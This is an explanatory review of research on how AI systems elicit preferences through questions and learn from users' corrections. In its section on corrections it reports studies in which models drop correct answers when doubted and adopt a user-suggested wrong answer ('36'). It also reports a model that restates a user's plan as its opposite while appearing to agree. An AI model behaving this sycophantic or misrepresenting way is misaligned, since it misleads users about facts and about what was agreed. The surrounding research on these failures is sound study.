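An assistant that asks "Do you mean fewer pages, or a one-page summary?" needs the answer for one document. If it edits reports for the same person every month, knowing what that person cares about in general would be more useful. An answer like "Fewer pages, keep the figures" isn't enough to learn that, because the person may always want figures, may want them only when the board has spending to approve, or may want them this once because a new board member asked.

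Preference elicitation tries to learn preferences that hold across many requests, including ones the person hasn't made yet, so researchers usually test it on new choices. After the questioning, the person picks between options the system hasn't asked about, and the researchers check how well the system predicted those picks.

### One round of questioning

In most methods, the system starts with a belief, which is a probability for each thing the person might value. It then repeatedly chooses a query, gets an answer and updates the belief. The system usually describes every option by a few features, such as speed or distance from obstacles, and assumes that the person gives each feature a certain weight. It can then use its estimates of the weights to judge options that the person has never seen.

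Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this loop in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how people want a car to drive. Some driving styles are hard for people to demonstrate or score with numbers, but people can watch two short drives and pick the one they prefer. The system generated the drives itself, choosing pairs whose comparison should give the most information about what the person prefers.

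Suppose a robot has to carry coffee past a laptop, and it considers three kinds of people equally likely. It shows a slow path that stays well clear of the laptop and a fast path that passes close to it. The person picks the slow path. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the person values | Belief before | Chance of picking the slow path | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly distance from the laptop | 33% | 95% | 63% |
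| Distance and speed equally | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Mostly speed | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The robot updates its probabilities by multiplying the starting probability of each type of person by the chance that this type would pick the slow path, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This nearly rules out someone who mostly values speed, so the next pair of paths should separate people who mostly value distance from those who value speed and distance equally.

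A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, as does any pairwise comparison, but an interactive system can choose which question to ask. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities if each one halves those that remain, whereas twenty comparisons of whatever happens to be available may mostly confirm what the system could already predict.

### Questions that people can answer

Sadigh and colleagues chose each query by how much of the belief about what a person wants its answer should remove. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that this measure gives the highest possible score to a useless query, a choice between two identical options. Whatever people want, they pick each option half the time, so either answer halves the probability of every possibility, and rescaling restores the original belief. The method had worked in practice because the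 computer's search usually settled on more useful pairs.

Even when the options differ, the difference may be too small to judge. If a robot's estimate of a person's preferred speed ranges from 0 to 10 meters per second, asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits that range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues chose queries by information gain instead. They showed that this gain equals the robot's uncertainty about which option the person will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the robot already knew what the person valued. In the coffee example, the robot is completely unsure which path the person will pick, but two of the three kinds of people would be nearly certain, so the question yields about 0.48 bits of information on average. If the two paths were identical, the robot would be just as unsure, but so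 would all three kinds of people, and the question would yield no information.

The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations of driving and of tossing objects, and with 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior the system learned from those questions.

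The system also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues had it stop once no question was expected to provide enough information to justify asking it. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared a rule based on how certain a robot is about the person's values with one based on how far its behavior might fall short of the best possible, and found the second more reliable. This fits the earlier point that a system can stay uncertain about things that don't affect what it should do. The robots in that study didn't choose what feedback they received, so the result may not fully apply to robots that ask questions.

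More recent work combines questions with demonstrations the robot has already seen. People who show a robot how to carry a mug may keep the mug upright but forget about how close it gets to them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot kept what it learned about features that people demonstrated carefully, discarded what it learned about features they neglected, and asked about those instead. It could also tell the person which feature it was uncertain about, much as a listener who asks "Who?" shows the speaker where the problem is.

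In simulations, this approach beat standard methods by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading information and explaining each query each helped the robot learn, and doing both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But people didn't clearly prefer them, and one said they weren't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest this worry was reasonable. When only one feature was in doubt, robots that kept directing attention to it learned quickly at first, then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others.

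The researchers told the people in this study what the robot should do, for example stay away from the laptop, and measured how well the robot recovered that goal. The participants weren't expressing their own preferences, so the study shows that good questions help a person pass on a goal they already have, which is easier than finding out what somebody wants.

### Asking in ordinary language

A robot that learns weights can only learn about features on its list. If nobody thought to include noise, no sequence of comparisons will show that a person wants a quiet robot. Language models can ask about almost anything and suggest features that a designer would have missed.

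*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of methods called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes, using one of three kinds of query.

| Kind of query | Example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Would you read this article about fusion cuisine? | Shows a concrete situation that the person may not have considered |
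| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | Covers a general preference with little effort |
| Open-ended question | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why? | Lets the person raise things the model didn't think of |

The 388 participants each described either which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. They then judged new articles, situations or addresses, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the interview. For comparison, some participants had up to five minutes to write their preferences as instructions for the model.

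The interviews led to better predictions than the written instructions in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, but the difference in the task about stealing bread could have been due to chance. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

One reason may be that people describe their own preferences badly. For email addresses, the written instructions seemed to make predictions slightly worse than having no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about unusual endings might have revealed this exception.

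These interviews were interactive in only one direction. The instructions told people not to ask follow-up questions, because the chatbot couldn't answer them. Someone who didn't understand a question could skip it or guess, much like a respondent in a standardized survey.

GPT-4 also chose its questions without explicitly calculating what was still uncertain about the person's preferences. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added this calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. In their system, OPEN, a language model lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate statistical model tracks how much the person seems to care about each feature and selects the most informative comparison. The language model then turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two made-up examples.

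About 40 people tried each version, and the researchers tested the predictions on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN did better than a language model that chose its own comparisons. Given the same answers, OPEN's statistical model also predicted people's choices better than the language model did. Wording mattered too, because people who had to interpret the raw lists of features did much worse. Answers to open-ended questions gave the language model far more usable information than comparisons did, but the statistical model couldn't use them.

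Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also means that a system could learn different things from what people say they care about and from what they choose.

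*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removed the fixed list of features. Its system has a language model list many possible answers to the problem it is trying to solve, discard those that conflict with earlier replies, propose questions, and ask the one with the highest information gain. Suppose the system is trying to guess a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict if the person's identity were known, so the question is nearly worthless. "Is this person European?" is much better, because knowing who the person is would usually settle the answer.

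In games of 20 Questions about animals, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time when told to ask informative questions and 93% of the time with this method. Without the step that discards possibilities conflicting with earlier replies, success fell to 25%, because the model's candidates still included animals that those replies had ruled out.

The method also improved film recommendations after five multiple-choice questions, but this was shown only with simulated users, who each had a written description of their tastes and so couldn't be undecided. Li and colleagues had found that simulated people gave results similar to those of real people on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

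The best kind of question may change during the conversation. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found in a user study of recommendation systems that people preferred questions about general attributes at the start and questions about specific items later, as their preferences became more definite. An assistant helping with the board report might first ask whether the figures matter and later show two versions of the same page.

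### Showing people what the system has inferred

A system can also tell people what it has concluded and let them change it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model first identified ten dimensions for each task, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each person then made 20 choices, and the system learned how much each dimension mattered to them.

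The named dimensions helped even when people never saw them. They made predictions more accurate than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Two options can differ in thousands of ways, and the named dimensions focus the system on differences that people are likely to care about.

Some participants also saw three of the system's inferences after each choice. They could either keep or remove each one, or move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much this improved predictions over using the named dimensions alone.

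| How people responded | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no clear change) |
| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their preferences that used their feedback. This includes the people who kept or removed inferences about films, whose feedback hadn't improved the predictions. A person's agreement that a summary describes them is therefore weak evidence that the system can predict what they will choose.

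### When the person knows the system is learning

The methods so far treat the person mainly as a source of answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea of an assistance game, which treats the person and the system as partners. Both want the outcome the person values, but only the person knows what that is at the start, and each can take the other's reasoning into account.

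In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. If the person ignores the robot, they will make two paperclips, which are worth slightly more than one of each. The robot concludes that the person prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9.

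Someone who knows the robot is learning does better by making one of each. This is worth 0.02 less to them immediately, but the robot can infer from it that they value the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. The person chose the action partly to communicate, and the robot interpreted it that way.

Shah, Freire and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a system should learn and act in the same process instead of finishing its questions before it starts work. Their example is a robot that must bake a pie while the person who wants it is busy. The robot doesn't know which filling to use, but it can make the dough and ask about the filling later. It can also skip questions that turn out not to matter.

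This is close to Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort. The person can keep the request short because they expect the colleague to ask if necessary, and the colleague can start work because they expect they can ask later.

An assistance game only works this well if the system has the right model of how the person behaves. Suppose an assistant asks in three different ways whether the figures matter, and the person says yes each time. If the assistant starts with no idea either way and assumes each answer has a 95% chance of being right, it will be more than 99.9% sure that the figures matter. But if the person was hurrying and each answer had only a 60% chance of being right, the assistant should be only 77% sure.

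Assuming that people are trying to teach can also backfire. Milli and Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that when a robot doesn't know whether people are choosing their actions to teach it, it is safer to take those actions at face value. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which relies on a model of the person to decide which questions are easy to answer.

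People also start conversations with wrong ideas about each other, but they can talk about the misunderstanding. Someone can say, "I was only being polite when I said the figures were fine." A system can use that remark only if its model allows for politeness, or if it can revise the model.

### When the question shapes the answer

Assistance games and Bayesian questioning both assume that a person's preferences exist before the first question, which psychologists have doubted for decades. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

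Slovic later argued that people often don't have a complete set of preferences before they are asked. They construct an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, and a different question brings different considerations to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this research to AI training and also points to framing effects, such as people choosing differently when a treatment's "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

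Preference reversals are a more serious problem for elicitation than careless answers. A system that offered choices between bets would infer that a person prefers the safe one, while a system that asked the person to price each bet would infer the opposite. Each could ask hundreds of questions, get consistent answers and reach high confidence in its conclusion. Neither would detect the problem unless it tried the other kind of question.

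Small changes to an interface can have similar effects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the wording of the question could shift the preferences people expressed, though the effect varied between tasks. The paper proposes using this effect deliberately, so that people's answers fit the formula a developer uses to interpret them. This can make the learned scores more accurate by the developer's standard, but it also shows that whoever writes the question can influence the answers.

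Telling someone a wrong inference about their preferences may even make it true. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, and many people don't notice and explain why they chose the rejected option. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites studies in which such swaps affected people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote. If an assistant wrongly tells someone "You usually prefer one-page summaries", they might therefore agree and then ask for one-page summaries more often.

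Studies of elicitation have rarely been able to rule out that the process itself shaped people's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues had people rank the features before answering any questions, to encourage consistent answers, and the ranking may have created some of the preferences the robot then learned. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people who gave feedback kept seeing the system's dimensions between choices and may have started to choose by them. Sessions in that study typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, so the results don't show whether the same preferences would have appeared a week later.

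Li and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind by comparing the judgments of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written instructions. They found no overall shift, which is some reassurance that the chatbot didn't push everyone in one direction. But both groups had just spent several minutes putting their preferences into words, so the comparison can't show how doing so affected those preferences. It would also miss changes that went in different directions for different people.

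If constructed preferences are a measurement error, the remedy is to make answers depend less on the question. A system can ask in several forms, vary the order and check whether the answers stay the same over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. Collecting more answers to the same question won't help, because the question's influence doesn't average out. *Aligning to Illusions* found that systematic errors in preference data did far more damage than the same proportion of random errors.

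But people often ask for help because they haven't worked out what they want. Someone who hears "Shorter in what way?" may realize only then that the board needs the figures. The question helps them, even though it changes their preference. People in the study by Li and colleagues said that the interviews raised things they hadn't considered, and the researchers count this as a benefit. Partners in conversation also create some of what they come to share, as when people in the tangram experiment came to call a figure "the ice skater", a name none of them had started with.

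Preferences differ from names, though, because a person has to live with the results of a preference, while a name only has to work for the two people using it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people's preferences form partly through their interactions with AI systems, so developers should measure and govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. By this standard, how a question changes someone's mind matters. "The board has to approve the budget, so would the figures help?" gives the person a reason they can assess. A preselected button that says "Remove figures" may change the answer just as much without giving a reason.

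The evidence supports the modest claim that interactive elicitation can predict people's choices after a few minutes of questions, often better than their own written descriptions can. These studies don't show that it finds preferences people already had. Accurate predictions can't establish that, because a preference created by a question can be just as predictable as one people already had.

An assistant can be useful without settling this question. If the person says the figures should stay, it can keep them in this report, note the answer and the reason, and ask again before applying the same rule to a report for the staff. If the person then sees the two versions side by side and prefers the one without figures, they probably hadn't decided, and the assistant should talk through the choice with them instead of averaging the two answers.

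## Can a system learn from being corrected in words?

Some misunderstandings become apparent only after the assistant has done the work. Someone who gets a one-page summary for the board can write, "No, I meant fewer pages, and keep the figures." This is third-position repair, a correction prompted by the reply. The correction can get the person the right version in the same conversation, and the developer can also use it to train the AI system to make the mistake less often.

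### Giving way and holding firm

People sometimes object to right answers, so an assistant shouldn't change its answer after every objection. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of factual questions correctly, and people ask "Are you sure?" after 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would question 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones. The question is a good reason to check the answer again, but an assistant that always abandoned its answer when questioned would abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

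An assistant should nearly always accept a correction about meaning, such as "No, I meant fewer pages," because the user knows what they meant. But a user who says "No, revenue was 36 million" may have misremembered, so the assistant should check the figure in the report.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how five models respond to doubts about facts. The researchers used about 5,100 math word problems. Roughly half can't be solved, such as one about the number of crayons in 16 rows of −6 crayons each, and the right response to those is to say so. After each answer, the researchers sent one of three challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" The number 36 was not the answer to any of the problems.

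The ranges in the table cover the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept (solvable problems) | Wrong answers put right (unsolvable problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 13–46% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 45–52% |

Changing an answer after a challenge helps most when the first answer is usually wrong. The DeepSeek model abandoned many right answers when challenged, but on the unsolvable problems, where only 18% of its first responses were correct, its score rose to an average of 54%. GPT-4o usually kept its answers whether they were right or wrong, including about three-quarters of the wrong ones, and its score on the unsolvable problems stayed at about 40%.

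Claude came closest to doing both until the researchers suggested an answer. When they asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. The suggestion made every model except GPT-4o more likely to answer 36.

The exact figures for DeepSeek need some caution because the paper also reports that the model's overall accuracy on solvable problems after a challenge was 37%, which is too low to fit the share of right answers it reportedly kept. More importantly, none of the challenges contained a correct answer or a reason, so the experiment shows how models react to doubt but is weaker evidence of how they respond to a clear correction like "No, I meant fewer pages." All five models are also older than the leading ones at the end of 2026.

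### Why early mistakes are hard to undo

A clear correction doesn't always work either. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, summarizes experiments by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which requests emerged over several turns instead of all at once. All the major models they tested did worse, and their unreliability more than doubled. Once a model had committed to a wrong assumption, it typically failed to recover. Bensen also describes a reanalysis that attributes the problem more to a mismatch of intent than to a lack of ability. On this account, when a conversation is unclear, models fall back on what most people would mean, and larger models do so more strongly. In the board example, they would go with the 60%.

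Another possible reason is that the wrong answer stays in the conversation, where the model reads it again each time it replies. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three problems with correcting a model by message. The model may spoil parts that were right, repeat the original mistake, or fix the mistake and then make new ones in the steps that follow.

They tested a simple alternative in which the user edits the mistake directly in the model's answer and deletes everything that depended on it, and the model continues from there. To test this at scale, they used one program that had the right answers to point out mistakes without revealing the final answer, and another to make the edits. The table shows the share of problems solved by the last round of corrections. It also includes a third method, where the model received the edited answer as a new message while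 the old one stayed in the conversation.

| Method | Math, Qwen2.5 7B | Math, Gemma 3 4B | Science, Qwen2.5 7B | Science, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no correction | 55.0% | 49.2% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Correction by message | 86.2% | 82.8% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| Edited answer sent as a message | 85.8% | 84.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| Edit in place | 92.8% | 87.6% | 69.1% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the improvement came from putting the correction exactly where it belonged. On the math problems, Qwen improved only when the old answer was also removed. Both explanations seem partly right, at least for small models like these.

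Choi and colleagues also asked experts to revise summaries written by a language model. The experts found editing less tiring than sending corrections and were happier with the results. They rated a combination of the two highest.

Editing works well for a wrong number or a faulty step, which the user can find and replace. If the assistant has written the wrong kind of document, there is no single sentence to fix. The closest the user can come to editing is to reword the original request and start again. That removes the misleading text, but also the exchange in which the assistant could have learned what this person means by a word like "shorter".

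### When the assistant misstates what was said

A misreading is harder to notice and correct if the assistant presents it as something already agreed. In one of Bensen's examples, a frustrated programmer says that the team will return to a framework and unify the code later, but needs to get away from it today. The model replies, "Got it. That's the right call today," then rules out unifying the code later. If the programmer misses this, the conversation continues as if the team no longer planned to return to the framework.

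Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families, and none detected the reversal without help. This is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs, because it comes from two cases in Bensen's own work sessions and Bensen alone judged the models' answers.

AI agents do seem to lose track of conversations often, though. *PersonaForge* (2026) sorted users' corrections of AI agents by type of error. About 7,000 concerned lost context, compared with 2,100 for a wrong approach, 1,900 for format errors and about 300 for made-up information. The study found corrections by searching for particular expressions, so it will have missed some and included remarks that weren't corrections.

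### When the problem is the relationship

Sometimes the person objects to how the assistant is treating them, and restating the request won't help. Therapists call such moments ruptures. The signs include open complaints and quieter ones, such as very short replies or agreeing without meaning it.

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 mental health experts with ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot. All three models put every rupture in the right broad category, while the experts did so 73% of the time. But the researchers had written the conversations from the same manual that defined the categories, so the clues were unusually plain. The experts often said they couldn't be sure without knowing the person's tone or how they usually talked.

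The experts rated the models' attempts to repair the ruptures as only moderately effective. They found that the models turned to problem-solving too quickly. Gemini, for example, proposed changing the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. The experts' own suggestions used all ten strategies in the manual, often several at once.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the models had to choose one strategy and write one reply, while the experts could describe a whole approach. Nobody rated the experts' suggestions, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better. It does show that recognizing a problem and repairing it are separate abilities, even in fairly recent models.

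### What words add to a comparison

A correction can also help a system learn what someone values. If a person prefers a ten-page report with figures to a one-page summary without them, the system can't tell from that choice alone whether the length or the figures mattered. If the person then says "Keep the figures," the system can learn that the figures did.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turned this into a calculation. Their method first estimates how positive or negative a remark is, then works out which features it is about. Some remarks judge everything the learner did ("Good job"). Others name something it should have done ("Top left would have been better") or a feature itself ("I think yellow is bad"). The method then assumes:

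Sentiment of the remark = sum of the values the person places on the features it is about + random noise

Suppose an assistant shortens a report, keeps the figures and simplifies the wording. It starts with an estimate of 0 for how much the person values each of these, and both remarks below have a sentiment of +3. (The numbers are invented, with a variance of 1 for each starting estimate and for the noise.)

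| Remark | Fewer pages | Figures | Simple wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| "I'm glad you kept the figures" | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |

"Good job" spreads the credit over everything the assistant did, much as a thumbs up would. The second remark gives all the credit to the figures and does not change the other two estimates.

To see what people say when nobody restricts them, the researchers had 104 pairs play a game. One player, the driver, steered a robot that collected colored shapes. The other, the adviser, could see what each shape was worth and sent advice after each round. Advisers often commented on features at first, then moved toward simple praise or criticism as the drivers improved. They judged what the driver had done in 63% of rounds, commented on features in 34%, and named a better move in only 6%.

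The researchers then replaced the human drivers with three artificial learners, and all three learned from people's remarks. The best one added assumptions about how cooperative speakers choose their words, and it performed nearly as well as the human drivers, who had the advantage of seeing the score.

### From a remark to several comparisons

Sumers and colleagues' basic method needs a list of features and a way to connect words to them. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, avoid the list by having a robot learn what remarks like "move faster" mean. Their method works as follows:

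1. The system learns to represent each movement as a point and each remark as a direction. It learns from pairs of movements with a description of how they differ, such as "move faster" if the second is faster. Nobody has to say which movement they prefer.
2. A person watches one movement and says, "Move farther from the stove." The system adds the direction of that remark to the point for the movement. The result stands for an imagined movement that is similar but farther from the stove.
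3. The system assumes that the person prefers the imagined movement to the real one, and adjusts its reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would for an ordinary comparison.
4. It also assumes that the person prefers this imagined movement to those that other remarks would have produced. The person could have asked for more speed but mentioned the stove, so distance probably matters more.

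A one-sentence remark about a single movement can supply many comparisons. In studies with ten people each, using a robot in a toy kitchen, people rated the result an average of 23.9% higher when the robot learned from remarks than when it learned from comparisons, and learning from remarks was 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing which movement to show next, instead of picking one at random, raised ratings by another 8.3%.

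The studies are small, and the fourth step relies on people mentioning what matters most, though they may instead mention what is easiest to describe. The method also pushes the changes it infers from remarks toward the same size, so "a little faster" and "much faster" count as changes of similar size. For the board report, the system would learn that the person wants fewer pages but not how many fewer.

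Keeping earlier remarks also helped. In simulations, Hirota and colleagues had the robot act on each remark and then discard it. Its movements improved, but it could get stuck switching between good movements without reaching the best one. The version that learned from all the remarks together didn't have this problem.

### Training on what users write next

People correct AI assistants every day without being asked. Developers can save those conversations and use each follow-up message as evidence about the answer before it.

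Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this without labelers or a reward model. They show the model the original request again, this time together with the user's follow-up, and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer:

Score of a token = log P(token, given the request and the follow-up) − log P(token, given the request alone)

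Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose the assistant wrote "Here is a one-page summary," and the word "summary" had a probability of 40%. If that probability drops to 2% when the model is also given the user's reply, "No, I meant fewer pages," the word's score is about −3. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

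The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen because users had given some kind of feedback in them. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies to general requests, the model's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and its score on hard math and coding requests fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

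With this method, what a model learns depends on how it already reacts to corrections. A model that accepts "Shouldn't it be 36?" would train itself to say 36, while one that ignores users would learn little from them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to push the model toward unsafe behavior.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the rewritten answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on new answers written without the feedback. The first column of results shows how often an AI judge preferred each version's replies to ChatGPT's original ones.

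| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original reply | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Answers rewritten using the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Their feedback added nearly six points on real users' conversations and only half a point on general requests. Ten people preferred the fully trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare them with replies from the version trained without feedback.

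The result also depended heavily on filtering. Training improved the score on real users' conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. One filter discarded a rewritten answer if a reward model scored it lower than the original, so training used a correction only if the reward model's scores supported it.

### When a correction teaches the model to guess

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got more discouraging results. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models to imitate these answers. Using the complaints from WildChat raised Vicuna 7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. WildBench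 scores fell for both models and both conversation collections when the complaints were used.

One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training models to infer unspoken wishes makes them follow clear instructions less closely. This is plausible because an answer that takes the user's complaint into account contains things the original request didn't mention. A model that learns to produce that answer from the request alone is learning to guess. The same problem appeared in the STaR-GATE experiments, where a model trained on ideal answers began to make up facts about users.

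A correction can also mean that the assistant should have asked a question. Suppose 40% of people who ask for a shorter report want a summary. When one of them says "I wanted a summary," trimming the report was still a reasonable guess, but the correction is a reason to ask next time. These methods instead train the model to give the answer that would have pleased that person.

Praise is also an unreliable guide. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic on average than other requests, partly because some users praised models for giving them harmful material.

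It is also hard to tell which messages are feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for feedback in complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes only that, on average, a user's feedback leads to an answer they like better. It notes that this won't hold in every conversation, because the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task or changed their goals.

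### Users who say nothing

A system that learns only from complaints can learn the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant trims every report, but 40% of people wanted a summary instead, and half of them complain. Then people ask for a summary in 20% of the conversations, and nobody asks for trimming, because everyone who wanted it got it. A developer who counted these corrections as votes would switch to summaries, which most people don't want.

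The obvious remedy, treating silence as approval, is unreliable because people often carry on, or leave, after a bad answer. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, counting it in an answer's favor if the user carries on without correcting the answer or repeating a preference.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It flagged a problem in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign of it. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer. Others got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask, which is the kind of misunderstanding that third-position repair should catch.

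The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The researchers also used an AI model to judge what counted as a failure. Abruptly ending a conversation could count as a sign of one, although satisfied people leave too. The researchers repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.4, and found fewer failures, but most were still invisible. However, this test used only single messages, and no user was present to react to the new answers.

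Asking users directly avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had users report when they were dissatisfied, then tested whether models could detect this dissatisfaction from the users' messages. On a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%, the models scored at most about 33%. Users' messages contain some clues to unspoken dissatisfaction, but far too few to identify it reliably.

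### One user or everyone

Even a clear, sincere correction leaves open how widely it applies. "Keep the figures" might apply to this report, every report this person writes for the board, or everyone's board reports. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a language model to turn feedback into rules for what to do, which makes corrections easy to reuse. But a rule such as "Keep the figures when shortening a report" doesn't record who wanted the figures or why.

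Users differ in the kind of answers they want. When Jin and colleagues had a language model summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% seemed to want full, informative answers and 36.0% short ones. Training one model on everyone's corrections would favor the larger group, so the researchers gave the model a short description of each user, based on earlier conversations. This raised its score from 52.0% to 54.9%. Liu and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences to follow for later work.

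Other methods keep what they learn separate for each person. UPSHIFT, for example, uses someone's past conversations to steer the answers they get, without changing the underlying model. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model could adapt to one user's style within about 50 exchanges and reverse that adaptation when the user's preferences flipped. Another language model simulated the user in those tests, so they don't show how well the model would adapt to a real person who corrects it only occasionally.

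If enough people agree on a correction to a fact or to the meaning of a common phrase, developers can reasonably use it to improve the model for everyone. A preference is safer to store only for the person who expressed it. If the wording doesn't make clear when the preference applies, the assistant can ask, "Should I keep the figures in all your board reports?"

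## Does being asked make people trust the answer too much?

People can correct a mistake only if they notice it, and a good clarifying question may make them less likely to look for one. *Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions before getting the assistant's answer, and the other half got it immediately.

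### An experiment with planted mistakes

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a choice left to the person. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but people could fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about the choices in two of the three parts.

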